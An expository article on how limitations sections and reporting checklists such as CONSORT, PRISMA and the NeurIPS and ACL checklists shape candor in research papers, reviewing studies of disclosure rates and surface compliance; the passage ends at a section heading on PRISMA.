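# Limitations sections and reporting checklists as requirements for candor in science

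## What limitations sections and reporting checklists require

A limitations section is the part of a research paper, often compulsory, where authors state their study's weaknesses. A reporting checklist sets out what a paper of a given kind should contain, and authors use it while writing or fill it in when they submit. Medical journals have used checklists since the 1990s. Conferences in machine learning and computational linguistics adopted both limitations sections and checklists mostly after 2019. Both are meant to get authors to say how their study went, because readers usually have little besides the paper to learn that from.

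A limitations section is an open request for self-criticism, so authors choose which weaknesses to mention and how much to say about each. A reporting checklist calls for particular facts, whether or not authors consider them weaknesses.

An invented trial makes the difference easier to see. Suppose researchers at two clinics randomly assign 120 people with chronic back pain either to an exercise programme or to usual care. In such a trial the person who enrols patients must not know which treatment the next patient will get, a safeguard called allocation concealment. A nurse who knows that the next place is in the exercise group can hold it for someone fit and cheerful. The safeguard matters in practice. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance to the main checklist for randomized trials, cite several studies in which trials with inadequate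 or unclear concealment yielded larger treatment effects than trials with adequate concealment. Item 18 of that checklist therefore covers the mechanism of allocation and any steps to hide the sequence. The invented researchers might answer it like this:

> A statistician outside the clinics prepared sequentially numbered, opaque, sealed envelopes. The enrolling nurse wrote the patient's name on each envelope before opening it.

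Their limitations paragraph might run:

> This study has several limitations. The sample was relatively small and came from two centres, which may limit generalisability. Follow-up was short. Larger trials should confirm these findings.

If the envelopes were thin enough to read through when held up to a lamp, and the researchers knew it, the answer to item 18 would be false unless it were changed, but every sentence in the limitations paragraph would still be true as written.

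The open request, though, lets authors report problems that whoever wrote the checklist could not foresee. Suppose that many of the older patients misread the pain scale and ticked the wrong end. No factual item on the checklist covers that mistake, but the authors can describe it in a limitations section if they are willing to.

### CONSORT and PRISMA

A reporting guideline lists the items that a paper on one kind of study should report. CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, is the guideline for randomized trials. It grew out of two 1994 initiatives, first appeared in 1996 and was revised in 2001 and 2010. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues published the current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement*, in April 2025, after a literature search, a three-round survey that began with 317 participants and a two-day meeting of 30 invited experts. It has 30 items and a diagram that tracks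 participants through the trial. Seven items are new, including data sharing, authors' conflicts of interest and how researchers assessed harms.

The 2025 revision of CONSORT also moved generalisability, meaning how far the results hold for other patients and settings, from its own item in the 2010 version into item 30, on limitations. That item covers possible bias, imprecision, generalisability and, where relevant, the number of analyses run (with enough comparisons, some will look significant by chance). It is an open request for self-criticism, guided by a few headings, in a checklist otherwise made up of requests for facts. Hopewell and colleagues add that research reports frequently omit limitations, and they recommend the layout that *The BMJ* suggests for discussion sections, which includes a separate place for strengths and weaknesses.

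They also print two published passages as examples of good reporting under item 30, but one is more candid than the other. In the first, from a heart trial, the researchers list as a limitation that 85% of the patients were men. They then mention that they used an older type of stent, but immediately add that published data show the newer type has no benefit in terms of death or heart attack. They raise this weakness in order to dismiss it, though they may well be correct. In the second, from a trial of knee surgery, the researchers report that some patients assigned to surgery never had it, so the true benefit of surgery could be somewhat greater than their main analysis suggests. This is much more useful because readers learn what went wrong and in which direction it may have pushed the result.

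Hopewell and colleagues state explicitly that the CONSORT checklist does not prescribe correct methods, so meeting it does not show that a trial is good. Under their guidance on randomization, for example, researchers who allocated patients by date of birth should describe that method precisely and not call it random. A paper that does this has reported its allocation method properly, but the trial is still likely to be biased.

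PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses) is the counterpart for systematic reviews, papers that collect and weigh the existing studies on a question. It dates from 2009, and Page, McKenzie and colleagues published the current version, *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, in 2021. The companion paper, *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, explains the reason for each item and gives examples from published reviews. The checklist is meant to help users judge how trustworthy and applicable a review's findings are, and to let other researchers repeat or update the work. Candor here covers both possible weaknesses in the included studies and possible faults in how the reviewers searched for and selected them.

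### The NeurIPS checklist and the ACL requirements

In computer science, conferences are a main venue for publication and their reviewers judge whole manuscripts, so conference rules serve the same function as journal policies in medicine. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the largest in machine learning. Its 2021 program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, announced its checklist in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021). They built on a reproducibility checklist from 2019 and on the broader impact statements that the conference had required in 2020. Their stated goal was for authors to think about the soundness, limitations and possible harms of their work, and preferably deal with any problems or at least document them, with as little added burden as possible. Authors had to complete the checklist, but they could choose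 whether to justify each answer and whether to print the checklist with an accepted paper.

The NeurIPS guidelines for 2022 did not require authors to justify their checklist answers. By 2024 authors had to justify every answer, whether "yes", "no" or "NA" (not applicable), according to Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*. The paper lists that year's 15 questions, which include whether the abstract's claims match a submission's contributions and also cover limitations, proofs, error bars, computing resources and ethics approval for research on people.

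The 2026 template from NeurIPS has 16 questions. The added one concerns large language models. Authors must declare them if they are an important, original or non-standard part of the core method, but need not if they only helped with writing, editing or formatting. Each answer needs a justification of one or two sentences, even if it is "N/A". The conference publishes the final checklist with the paper, and it desk-rejects any submission without one, before it reaches a reviewer.

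Question 2 is whether the paper discusses the limitations of the work. Under the guidance beneath it, authors should point out strong assumptions and how the results hold up when those assumptions fail. They should also reflect on the scope of their claims if they tested on only a few datasets or with a few runs, and on conditions that degrade performance, such as poor lighting for a face recognition system. Answering the question is much easier than following this guidance, because a "yes" and a section number are enough. The other answers are awkward to give, because "N/A" means that the paper has no limitations and "no" means that it has some but does not discuss them.

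The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language processing, has used both limitations sections and reporting checklists. In 2022 one of the field's leading conferences, Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), made a limitations section compulsory. Its call for papers required a section titled "Limitations" after the conclusions and before the references. The section did not count towards the page limit, and papers without it would be rejected automatically. The program chairs of EMNLP (2022) reported 4,190 full submissions and 225 desk rejections for various reasons, including a missing limitations section.

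The *Responsible NLP Research checklist* is now part of the submission form for ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing service that ACL conferences share. The program chairs of another 2022 ACL conference developed it with several colleagues, drawing largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. Its first question is whether the authors described the limitations of their work. Authors who answer "yes" identify the relevant section, and those who answer "no" give a reason or the missing information. Submissions that systematically fail to do either face desk rejection. The guidance allows limitations to form part of the conclusion, which makes it looser about their placement than the 2022 EMNLP rule.

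Other questions on the same form concern facts that authors might prefer to leave out. The reported computing budget should include all experiments, not only the final runs that produced the results. Authors should also report their searches for good model settings, even if the searches ended early or found nothing better. The thin envelopes in the invented back-pain trial are the same kind of fact.

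### Terms, and five questions to put to a mandate

Reporting guidelines take effect only when a journal or conference endorses or enforces them. A journal endorses a guideline by saying that authors should follow it, without checking whether they did. It enforces a guideline by requiring compliance, for example through a compulsory checklist or an editor who compares the manuscript with the guideline. Many journals endorse CONSORT, as does the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Hopewell and colleagues report that endorsement is associated with better reporting, but acknowledge that nobody can prove the link is causal. NeurIPS and EMNLP use desk rejections to enforce their requirements, but only to ensure that a checklist or section is present.

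Completeness of reporting is the share of applicable guideline items that a paper reports adequately. If 25 items apply to the back-pain trial and the paper reports 20 of them adequately, its completeness is 80%. In a risk-of-bias assessment, an independent reviewer judges, domain by domain, how a study's design or conduct could have distorted its result. The trial that allocated patients by date of birth could score well on completeness and badly on risk of bias. Conversely, Hopewell and colleagues note that some trials had concealed the allocation properly, as their protocols showed, even though their papers never mentioned concealment.

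A mandate can go wrong through boilerplate or surface compliance. Boilerplate is disclosure so general that it would fit many other papers and tells the reader little about this one, as in the invented limitations paragraph above. Surface compliance means meeting the form of a requirement without supplying what it was meant to elicit, for instance by ticking "yes" to the limitations question and pointing to a paragraph of boilerplate. A self-acknowledged limitation is a weakness that authors state in their own work. Structured candor is a required, itemized account of what could be wrong with a piece of work, supplied by whoever did it. Parts of CONSORT and the conference checklists come close to this, although many of their items concern plain description.

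Researchers studying a mandate can investigate any of five questions, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the next.

1. Is the disclosure present? An editorial assistant can settle this in seconds by looking for a heading or a tick.
2. Is it complete? Someone has to compare the paper with the list, item by item, and decide what counts as adequate.
3. Is it specific? One rough test is whether the passage could move to another paper without alteration. The sentence about the nurse and the envelopes could not move far.
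4. Is it true? The paper alone cannot settle this. It takes a protocol, the raw data, the code or an independent assessment, or in the invented case a look at the envelopes.
5. Does it change anything? The authors might soften their conclusions, or a reader might trust the result less. If neither happens, even an accurate disclosure has had little effect on what people believe.

### Why a mandate might work, and why it might not

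Checklists are likely to help somewhat, if only because people forget things. A researcher may never think to describe the envelopes used to conceal treatment assignments, and a checklist item can remind them. Beygelzimer and colleagues hoped that their questions would raise issues that authors might not otherwise have considered. ACL Rolling Review encourages authors to look at its list early, on the theory that it will influence both their research and how they report it. In a trial, a reminder before the start can still lead researchers to use thicker envelopes.

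A mandate also makes admitting weaknesses less damaging to authors. If only one paper in ten admits them, that paper looks worse than the others, but when every paper has to, readers can infer less from an admission. Checklists make authors more accountable too, because each answer is a definite statement under their names once the paper is published, and a false answer is harder to explain away than an omission.

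One reason to doubt that these requirements produce candor is that admitting a limitation can get a paper rejected. NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review both acknowledge in their guidance that authors may fear this, and reply that it might be worse if reviewers discovered a limitation the paper had not acknowledged. That is a good reason to disclose weaknesses that reviewers can see in the paper, such as a small number of datasets, but it gives authors almost no reason to disclose weaknesses that only they know about, where disclosure matters most. Both also promise to instruct reviewers not to penalize honesty, and NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its handbook that they should generally reward authors for being open about limitations. Such instructions are hard to enforce, since a reviewer who marks a paper down for an admitted flaw can always cite the flaw itself.

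In the short term, authors have good reason to admit general limitations rather than specific ones. A vague paragraph on sample size and future work takes ten minutes to write, satisfies the rule and gives a hostile reviewer little to quote. At EMNLP in 2022, it also did not count toward the page limit.

Automatic sanctions apply to missing sections and checklists because these are easy to spot. Reviewers have to judge whether the answers are accurate, but they have many other things to assess and usually have access only to the submission. The 2026 NeurIPS handbook invites them to "feel free" to use the checklist when they prepare a review. A reviewer of the back-pain trial who used the checklist would find a clear answer about opaque envelopes but could not inspect the envelopes.

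## What authors write in limitations sections

### Medical papers before strong mandates

*Limitations are not properly acknowledged in the scientific literature* (Ioannidis, 2007) reported that only one of 25 top-cited journals encouraged authors, in its instructions or policies, to discuss limitations. Ioannidis also searched 400 articles from 2005, the first 50 of that year in each of eight journals. Only 67 (17%) used a word denoting limitations in reference to their own work, and five had a separate limitations section. Words with the root "importan" appeared in 289 (72%). Four abstracts contained the word "limitation", but none described a weakness that materially affected the conclusions.

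Ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues (2013) point out in *All That Glitters Isn't Gold* that a word search probably undercounts admitted limitations. A sentence such as "only 40 patients completed follow-up" has no obvious word to search for. They instead had pairs of reviewers read 300 papers, the first ten clinical studies that each of 30 medical journals published in 2007. When they planned the survey, they assumed that 30% would mention a limitation, but 219 (73%) did, with a median of three limitations each. Measurement error came up most often, followed by study populations that differed from patients at large. Many readers get no further than the abstract, where only 16 papers (5%) mentioned a limitation.

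The same reviewers judged that in 183 of the 219 papers with a stated limitation (84%), authors had not toned down their conclusions to reflect it. Some of those limitations may have been too small to matter, and some conclusions may already have been modest, so the 84% doesn't measure misconduct. It does suggest that authors often admit a weakness without acting on it. The odds that a paper stated a limitation were about 2.3 times as high in general medical journals as in specialty journals, but authors in the general journals were no more likely to temper their conclusions.

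Papers with industry support reported 0.64 fewer limitations on average, after adjustment for journal, study type, sample size and quality, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 1.26. Companies may simply fund better trials, which have fewer weaknesses to report. The adjustment for quality was too crude to rule this out, because a randomized trial counted as good if it had either concealed allocation or a proper random sequence.

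These counts cover only published limitations, so they cannot detect any that authors may have known about but left out. Ter Riet and colleagues observe that it is often easier to plan a flawless study than to carry one out, and that readers can look up a plan in a trial register but rarely see a log of what happened. They imagine a trial in which a later chemical analysis shows that the drug contained a tenth of the intended active compound. Readers would not know unless the researchers told them. There is a little direct evidence that authors withhold such things, though it comes from a tiny sample. Horton surveyed all contributors to ten *Lancet* papers in 2002 and found that they often admitted important weaknesses when he asked, but had left them out of the published article.

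### What peer review adds

Some limitations get into papers because a reviewer or editor asks for them. Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet (2019), in *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations*, compared the submitted and published versions of 446 randomized trial reports from 2015 in 27 BioMed Central journals and *BMJ Open*. These journals make the original manuscripts public, so the researchers could run software on both versions to find sentences that acknowledge a limitation. The software had been correct about 91.5% of the time in a formal evaluation.

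The average number of limitation sentences rose by 1.39 between drafts, from 2.48 to 3.87. When the researchers adjusted for the journal's impact factor, the size of its editorial team and the authors' command of English, the estimated increase fell to 0.62 and its interval included zero. The unadjusted figure is probably the better estimate, because it compares each paper with its own earlier draft, and those characteristics don't change between drafts.

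Most of the 202 manuscripts submitted without a limitation sentence were also published without one. Sixty-three (31%) gained at least one, while eight manuscripts that had started with some lost them all. That left 147 of the 446 published trials (33%) with none, not far from the 27% that ter Riet and colleagues had found by reading. The sample contains only accepted papers, so it cannot show whether candid manuscripts were rejected more often.

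Keserlioglu and colleagues also measured hedging, the use of words such as "may", "could" and "suggest" that weaken a claim. Their software gave each hedge a weight from 1 to 5 and divided the total by the length of the discussion section. The average score barely rose, from 7.07 to 7.30 per 100 words. In the two papers with the largest rise and the largest fall, they saw reviewers asking authors to tone down some statements and to make others less speculative. These requests could cancel out in the average. The score also covers the whole discussion section, so reviewers may have softened the one or two sentences that state the main claim without changing it much. The study does show that authors added admissions of limitations without becoming more cautious overall.

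### A rise without a rule

Stating limitations became more common in management research even though the field had no established standard for reporting them. Brutus, Aguinis and Wassmer (2013), in *Self-Reported Limitations and Future Directions in Scholarly Reports*, coded 1,276 empirical articles from five leading management journals, sampled every five years. The share of articles stating at least one limitation rose from 44.6% in 1982 to 82.9% in 2007. The share admitting limitations in internal validity (whether the study shows cause and effect) rose from 25% to 66%.

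Brutus and colleagues cite earlier work by Aguinis showing that the typical design, measures and analyses in management research had changed little over 20 years, so the research had not become worse. Authors were describing much the same weaknesses more often, presumably because reviewers and colleagues had come to expect them to.

Brutus and colleagues also checked whether the stated limitations fitted the studies. They used the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no facts, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Authors who had observed people without running an experiment were more likely to admit doubts about their measures (0.23) and about cause and effect (0.12). Authors who had run experiments were less likely to raise doubts about their measures (−0.14). If every limitations paragraph were boilerplate, the study's design should have made no difference. These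 correlations are weak, but they are in the direction that honest reporting would produce.

How often papers state limitations also varies widely by field. Brutus and colleagues compare their results with earlier surveys, in which 75% of articles in industrial-organizational psychology and 88.5% in leadership research had a stated limitation. Ioannidis's figure was much lower, at 17%, but his journals included *Physical Review Letters* and the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*, so part of the gap between his figure and ter Riet's is probably due to differences between medicine and physics or chemistry.

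Some researchers in fields with high counts still find the reporting inadequate. In *Looking our limitations in the eye*, Clarke, Alley and colleagues (2024) called for more thorough and honest reporting in psychology, where repeated failures to reproduce earlier findings had damaged confidence. Ross and Bibler Zaidi (2019) complain in *Limited by our limitations* that authors in medical education too often describe their limitations generically, and ask them to explain what each one implies for the results.

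### Sixteen thousand compulsory and voluntary sections

Computational linguistics is a better test because its conferences began requiring limitations sections after a period when few papers included them. EMNLP made the section compulsory in 2022, and ACL did so in 2023. For *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) collected the limitations sections of 16,067 papers from the two conferences between 2020 and 2025.

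Before the rule, fewer than 10% of papers had a separate limitations section. The share rose immediately to 97.8% at EMNLP 2022, and it reached 100% by EMNLP 2025. Management journals had taken 25 years to go from 45% to 83%. Despite the threat of automatic rejection, 30 accepted papers at EMNLP 2022 lacked the required section, and the researchers found no passage on limitations anywhere in 10 of them.

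Thaeprasit and colleagues wrote a codebook, a list of types of limitation with definitions, to classify the statements in the sections. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large language model from Google, assigned types to each statement. The model could also propose new types, which the researchers reviewed before adding them. On 150 papers that people had also coded, the model agreed with the human coders about as well as they agreed with one another. Agreement among the humans was moderate, at 0.644 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

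The table gives their figures for the median length of a section and the average number of distinct types of limitation in it.

| Year | ACL: median words | ACL: types per section | EMNLP: median words | EMNLP: types per section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 142 | 1.63 | 152.5 | 1.90 |
| 2021 | 191 | 2.44 | 150.5 | 1.70 |
| 2022 | 171.5 | 2.47 | 138 | 2.49 |
| 2023 | 138 | 2.89 | 146 | 2.89 |
| 2024 | 139 | 2.91 | 150 | 2.93 |
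| 2025 | 139 | 2.89 | 139 | 3.02 |

Thaeprasit and colleagues conclude that authors now fit more kinds of limitation into roughly the same space, as the average number of types rose from 1.63 at ACL 2020 to 3.02 at EMNLP 2025. Making the section mandatory may not explain this rise, because two thirds of the increase at ACL had happened by 2022, while the section was still voluntary there. EMNLP required the section that year, but its papers listed about as many types on average as the ACL papers that included one voluntarily (2.49 versus 2.47), in sections about a fifth shorter.

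The early averages are also shaky. The reported percentages imply only about 77 sections from 2020 and 88 from 2021, compared with more than 6,000 from 2025. Authors wrote those early sections voluntarily, and we can't know how the other 90% would have written theirs.

The codebook may account for part of the later increase. It grew from 18 types of limitation to 40, and almost all the additions came after the model had coded the papers from 2020 to 2022. For those papers, the model had to add a new type when a limitation fit none of those listed. In the trial on hand-coded papers, it did so in 61% of the cases where people thought a new type was needed, and it usually fitted the rest into an existing type. From 2023, the model could choose the new types from the list. The average rose from about 2.5 to 2.9 that year and has barely changed since. Recoding the 2022 papers with the final codebook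 would show how much of that rise came from the change in codebook.

### The growth of scope limitations

The content of the sections also changed. Thaeprasit and colleagues use "scope limitation" for a boundary researchers set themselves, such as the languages they studied or the model sizes they tested. About 30% of sections contained one in 2020, and over 65% did in 2025. "Methodological constraints", restrictions built into the chosen method, peaked in 2021 and then fell sharply. Scope limitations overtook them as the most common type at EMNLP 2022, the first conference with the rule.

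Requiring a limitations section could well lead authors to admit mostly what reviewers can already see, since those admissions carry the least risk. For example, writing "We tested only English" is safer than disclosing a flaw in the method, which would cast doubt on the reported results.

However, large language models spread through the field at the same time, giving researchers a new limitation to report. The fastest-growing kind of scope limitation concerns model size. Researchers report, for example, that they tested only models with fewer than 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) because they lacked the computing power for larger ones. Such statements appeared in one limitations section in 2020 and in 1,097 in 2025. Thaeprasit and colleagues give the spread of these models as a rival explanation for the shift and do not claim that the rule caused it.

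The rise in scope limitations is more credible than the corresponding fall in methodological constraints. Human coders often disagreed about whether a section contained a methodological constraint (alpha was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for scope). Several limitation types added after 2022 also cover weaknesses that the model might earlier have classified as methodological constraints.

Some evidence suggests that scope limitations reflect real circumstances. They appeared in 63.6% of papers with no author from a large company, but in 56.6% of papers written entirely by people at large companies, who presumably can afford to test more. This was the only one of the 40 types on which the two groups differed significantly.

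Weaknesses that would make a reported result wrong appear much less often in these sections. Only 1.8% of them mention data leakage, where test questions may have entered a model's training data and inflated its score, and 1.1% mention a gap in reproducibility, such as incomplete code. Thaeprasit and colleagues write that their data capture "what is said rather than what is true", so nobody can tell from the sections alone how many papers had these problems.

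### Do all fields confess to the same things?

If limitations sections were mostly boilerplate, papers on very different subjects might list the same weaknesses. Thaeprasit and colleagues examined this in 6,742 papers from 29 research areas. For each area, they checked whether each of the 40 types of limitation was more or less common than in the field as a whole. Only 32 of the 1,160 pairs of area and type differed significantly. For example, papers on human-centred language technology mentioned societal and ethical risks 5.8 times as often as expected, and papers on efficient models mentioned sensitivity to their settings 3.5 times as often. The researchers read the other 97% of pairs as evidence of "field-wide homogeneity".

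That inference is too strong, because a pair that fails the test could be the same as the rest of the field or quite different. Some of 1,160 tests will give significant results by chance, so the researchers used a standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold for each test from 0.05 to 0.05 divided by 1,160, or about 1 in 23,000. Many of the limitation types are also rare. An average area has around 230 papers in this sample, and privacy and security risks come up in 1.2% of sections overall, so about three papers in such an area should mention them. If six did, the true rate might be double the average, and the test would almost certainly miss it.

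Thaeprasit and colleagues also have more direct evidence. When they grouped research areas by the limitations their papers reported, about 88% of papers fell into one group whose mix of limitations nearly matched the whole field's. The areas are probably similar at this level of description, but the types of limitation are broad. A translation paper that covers only two languages and a summarization paper that covers only news articles both count as having a scope limitation, although neither paper's sentence about it would fit in the other. The counts therefore don't measure how much of the text is boilerplate, which would require comparing the sentences themselves.

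### What surrounds an admission

Besides stating limitations, three quarters of the limitations sections in the ACL and EMNLP collection mention future work, 41% defend a limitation by pointing to outside constraints or common practice, and 29% repeat that the method performed well. Thaeprasit and colleagues wanted to know whether authors place these statements strategically, for instance by admitting a limitation and then promising to fix it.

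The researchers took every case in which a limitation was immediately followed by another kind of statement, and found that 40.2% of those statements were about future work. This figure proves little on its own, because future work is so common in these sections that it would often follow a limitation even if authors arranged their sentences at random. The researchers used a permutation test to find out how often that would happen.

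Suppose a section states a strong result, then a limitation, then a promise of future work, in one sentence each. These three sentences could be arranged in six orders. The limitation comes last in two of them, directly before the future work in two, and directly before the strong result in two. If the order were random, future work would therefore come directly after the limitation in half of the cases where the limitation isn't last.

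Thaeprasit and colleagues did the same for the whole collection by computer. They shuffled the statements within each paper's section 2,000 times, changing only their order, and recounted each time. In the shuffled sections, future work followed a limitation in 32.8% of cases on average, 7.4 percentage points below the real figure. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Justifications also followed limitations a little more often in the real sections than in the shuffled ones (19.7% against 17.0%), as did descriptions of steps the authors had already taken to address the problem (8.2% against 6.3%).

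Claims of strong performance, by contrast, were unusually common just before a limitation and unusually rare just after one. When the limitation was that the method had performed worse than its rivals or only slightly better, such a claim came immediately before it in 23.3% of cases, compared with 9.1% in the shuffled sections.

The test shows only that the order is not random, which would be true of most prose. Thaeprasit and colleagues call the sequence of limitation and future work a "soft landing" and suggest that it may cushion the admission, but they acknowledge that they cannot confirm intent. It is also natural to explain a problem before its remedy. The placement of strong results is more suggestive of cushioning, since "our method works well, although it trails the best system" puts the good news first when the opposite order would have been just as clear.

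Some authors write a limitations section without admitting any limitation. In 2025, the model found no limitation in the limitations sections of 90 papers (1.4%). The researchers read these sections and found that weaknesses appeared only as plans for future work. An author might write that future research should extend the work beyond two datasets, without saying that the study used only two. A careful reader can infer the limitation, but this is surface compliance, in a year when nearly every paper had the right heading. The true share is probably higher than 1.4%, because even a vague remark about generalization counted as a limitation.

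### The charge of ritual absolution

Limitations sections might even do harm. *The Trouble With "Limitations" In Science*, a blog post by Neuroskeptic for *Discover* magazine, compares them to confession for someone who would rather confess regularly than stop sinning. The section becomes a "ritual cleansing" that makes poor practice seem acceptable. Authors come to feel that a weakness they have acknowledged is no longer open to criticism. Other researchers see such papers published, conclude that the weakness cannot be serious, and see no reason to fix it.

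Neuroskeptic thinks reviewers share the blame. A reviewer who finds a serious flaw in a paper, but would feel harsh rejecting it, can recommend accepting it if the authors list the flaw as a limitation. Everyone involved then has a clear conscience, even though the flawed study has been published.

The surveys partly fit this account. Keserlioglu and colleagues found that the number of limitation sentences increased during peer review while the language of the discussion stayed as confident as before, and ter Riet and colleagues found that most authors who admitted a limitation left their conclusions unchanged. But neither result shows that the admission made anyone more tolerant of the flaw. To show that, we would need to know what the authors and reviewers would have done without a limitations section. The reviewer might have rejected the paper, as Neuroskeptic hopes, or the same paper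 might have appeared with the flaw unmentioned, as happened with many papers in 2005 and 2007.

Neuroskeptic also concedes the other side's main point, that an acknowledged limitation at least gives readers information they can use. If the researchers in the invented back-pain trial wrote that a nurse could read the allocation through the envelopes, someone combining several trials of exercise could give theirs less weight, however positive its conclusion. The disclosure would be just as useful if they had added it grudgingly because a reviewer insisted.

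The strength of this reply depends on what authors state. It is strongest for faults in carrying out a study, which readers cannot discover for themselves. It is weaker for most scope limitations, since an attentive reader would find them in the methods section, although stating them plainly still saves time and helps people who are new to the field. It fails if, as Neuroskeptic suspects, authors fill the section with trivial problems in place of serious ones. Presenting a few minor flaws as "the limitations" implies that there are no major ones, so a reader who trusts the list is worse informed than one who had no list.

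Reformers in psychology have tried to set a standard that would rule this out. Hoekstra and Vazire (2021), in *Aspiring to greater intellectual humility in science*, ask researchers to own their limitations as well as be transparent about them. Owning them, according to a passage quoted in Science News' *Scientists should report results with intellectual humility. Here's how*, means "foregrounding them, taking them seriously, and accepting their consequences". By that standard, the 5% of medical papers with a limitation in the abstract, and the 16% of those admitting one whose authors tempered their conclusions, are better measures of candor than the 73% with a limitation somewhere in the text. These two figures still don't show whether the weaknesses authors mentioned were the serious ones. Determining that takes an outside judgment, such as a risk-of-bias assessment.

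## Clinical reporting before and after CONSORT and PRISMA

Many CONSORT items are easier to score than a limitations section because the scorer only has to check whether a paper includes a specific detail, such as how the researchers concealed the allocation. Since the guideline appeared in 1996, dozens of research teams have checked trial reports against it to see whether reporting became more complete.

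Studies of whether these guidelines improve reporting have mostly used two designs. One compares papers in the same journals before and after the journals endorsed the guideline, so any improvement may continue an earlier trend. The other compares papers in endorsing journals with papers in non-endorsing journals. Trends over time affect this comparison less, but the endorsing journals may already have had more careful editors or better-funded authors. In both designs, journals choose whether to endorse, whereas randomized trials assign patients to treatments by chance.

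### The Cochrane review of CONSORT

In *Consolidated standards of reporting trials (CONSORT) and the completeness of reporting*, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) pooled 50 such evaluations for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. The evaluations covered 16,604 trials and the 1996 and 2001 versions of the checklist. They counted a journal as endorsing CONSORT if its instructions recommended or required it, if an editorial supported it, or if authors had to submit a checklist or flow diagram.

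The results are risk ratios. If 60% of papers in one group and 40% in the other report an item adequately, the risk ratio is 1.5. Turner and colleagues gave 99% confidence intervals instead of the usual 95% because they had little trust in the designs of the studies they were pooling.

Twenty-nine evaluations allowed a comparison of journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not. Papers in endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five. The difference was largest for allocation concealment, which 45% of trials in endorsing journals described adequately, compared with 22% elsewhere. Turner and colleagues also compared trials from before and after CONSORT's publication, regardless of whether the journal endorsed it. The table gives risk ratios from both comparisons for five items.

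| What the paper should report | Endorsing vs non-endorsing journals (99% interval) | After vs before CONSORT (99% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers concealed the allocation | 1.81 (1.25–2.61) | 1.61 (1.23–2.10) |
| How they generated the random sequence | 1.59 (1.38–1.84) | 1.67 (1.14–2.45) |
| How they chose the sample size | 1.61 (1.13–2.29) | 2.45 (1.37–4.39) |
| How many participants each analysis included | 1.23 (0.98–1.55) | 1.57 (0.91–2.70) |
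| What treatments the groups received | 1.00 (0.95–1.05) | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |

Only 11 evaluations followed the same journals from before endorsement to after it. In these, the share of trials that reported how many participants were analysed rose from 38% to 76%, and reporting of adverse events improved (risk ratio 1.39). Reporting of allocation concealment did not improve significantly, although it showed the largest gap between endorsing and non-endorsing journals. Reporting of how the random sequence was generated did not improve significantly either (risk ratio 1.46, confidence interval 0.99 to 2.16). Reporting of blinding, meaning who knew which treatment each patient was getting, did not improve at all.

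Even for items with high ratios, the share of trials that reported them adequately was often low. Fewer than 9% of trials from before CONSORT fully described how researchers generated the random sequence, and fewer than 18% did afterwards. These percentages probably understate the quality of reporting in leading Western journals, because they are heavily weighted by one very large evaluation of traditional Chinese medicine trials. But even in journals that endorsed CONSORT, more than half of the trials did not adequately describe allocation concealment.

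### Easy items and awkward ones

Some of the items that did not improve have always been well reported, such as the description of the exercise in trials of exercise for back pain. If 90% of papers already report an item, the risk ratio cannot exceed 1.11 even if every paper starts to report it. If only 22% do, the ratio can exceed 4. The large ratios in the table therefore partly reflect how rarely authors used to report those items.

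Allocation concealment is more revealing, since describing it can expose a serious flaw. Researchers who used a central telephone service to allocate patients lose nothing by saying so and may just need a reminder, but those who left an open list on the nurse's desk have a reason to stay silent. A rise in reporting from 22% to 45% could come entirely from researchers with nothing to hide, and none of these evaluations can show whether it did.

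The 2001 CONSORT checklist asked authors to discuss possible bias and imprecision under an item called "interpretation". The risk ratio for that item after CONSORT's publication was 0.99, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.01. An interval that narrow implies that assessors passed nearly every paper both before and after. The high pass rate probably reflects a low standard more than good discussion of bias.

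Later audits found more improvement in the reporting of limitations. *Assessment of reporting quality of randomized controlled trials* compared trials of a group of dietary fibres from before 2010 with later ones. Reporting improved significantly on 15 of 36 items, but the reporting of harms was not one of them. The odds that a paper discussed its limitations were 10.5 times as high in the later period, though the interval around that estimate ran from 1.9 to 110, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

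Wilson, Burnett and colleagues (2018), in *Completeness of reporting of randomised controlled trials*, scored a sample of 177 stroke trials from 1997 to 2016 on the ten CONSORT items that experts had picked as most important. Reporting of many items improved over the period, including trial registration and access to the protocol, but reporting of harms and funding did not increase significantly.

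Changes to outcomes are even harder to audit. Suppose the researchers in the back-pain trial planned to measure pain at six months, saw no difference, and made the three-month result their main outcome instead. Under CONSORT, authors should report such a change. If a paper mentions no change, readers need the protocol to tell whether there was none or the authors did not report it.

In *An Investigation of the Shortcomings of the CONSORT 2010 Statement*, Stevely, Dimairo and colleagues (2015) reviewed 68 group sequential trials, in which researchers analyse the data at planned points and may stop early. Most of the trials had appeared in prominent journals, and the median trial fully reported 26 of 37 CONSORT items. Yet in 45 trials (66%) the reviewers could not determine whether the outcomes had changed, because they could not get the protocol and its amendments. A paper can therefore report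 most of the checklist items and still leave readers unable to rule out a change of outcomes, which can seriously undermine a trial.

Stevely and colleagues added questions specific to this design because CONSORT 2010 had only general items on interim analyses. Trials that stop early can give biased estimates of the treatment effect. Statisticians have methods to correct for this, but only three of the 46 trials that stopped early reported using one.

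### PRISMA and the other guidelines

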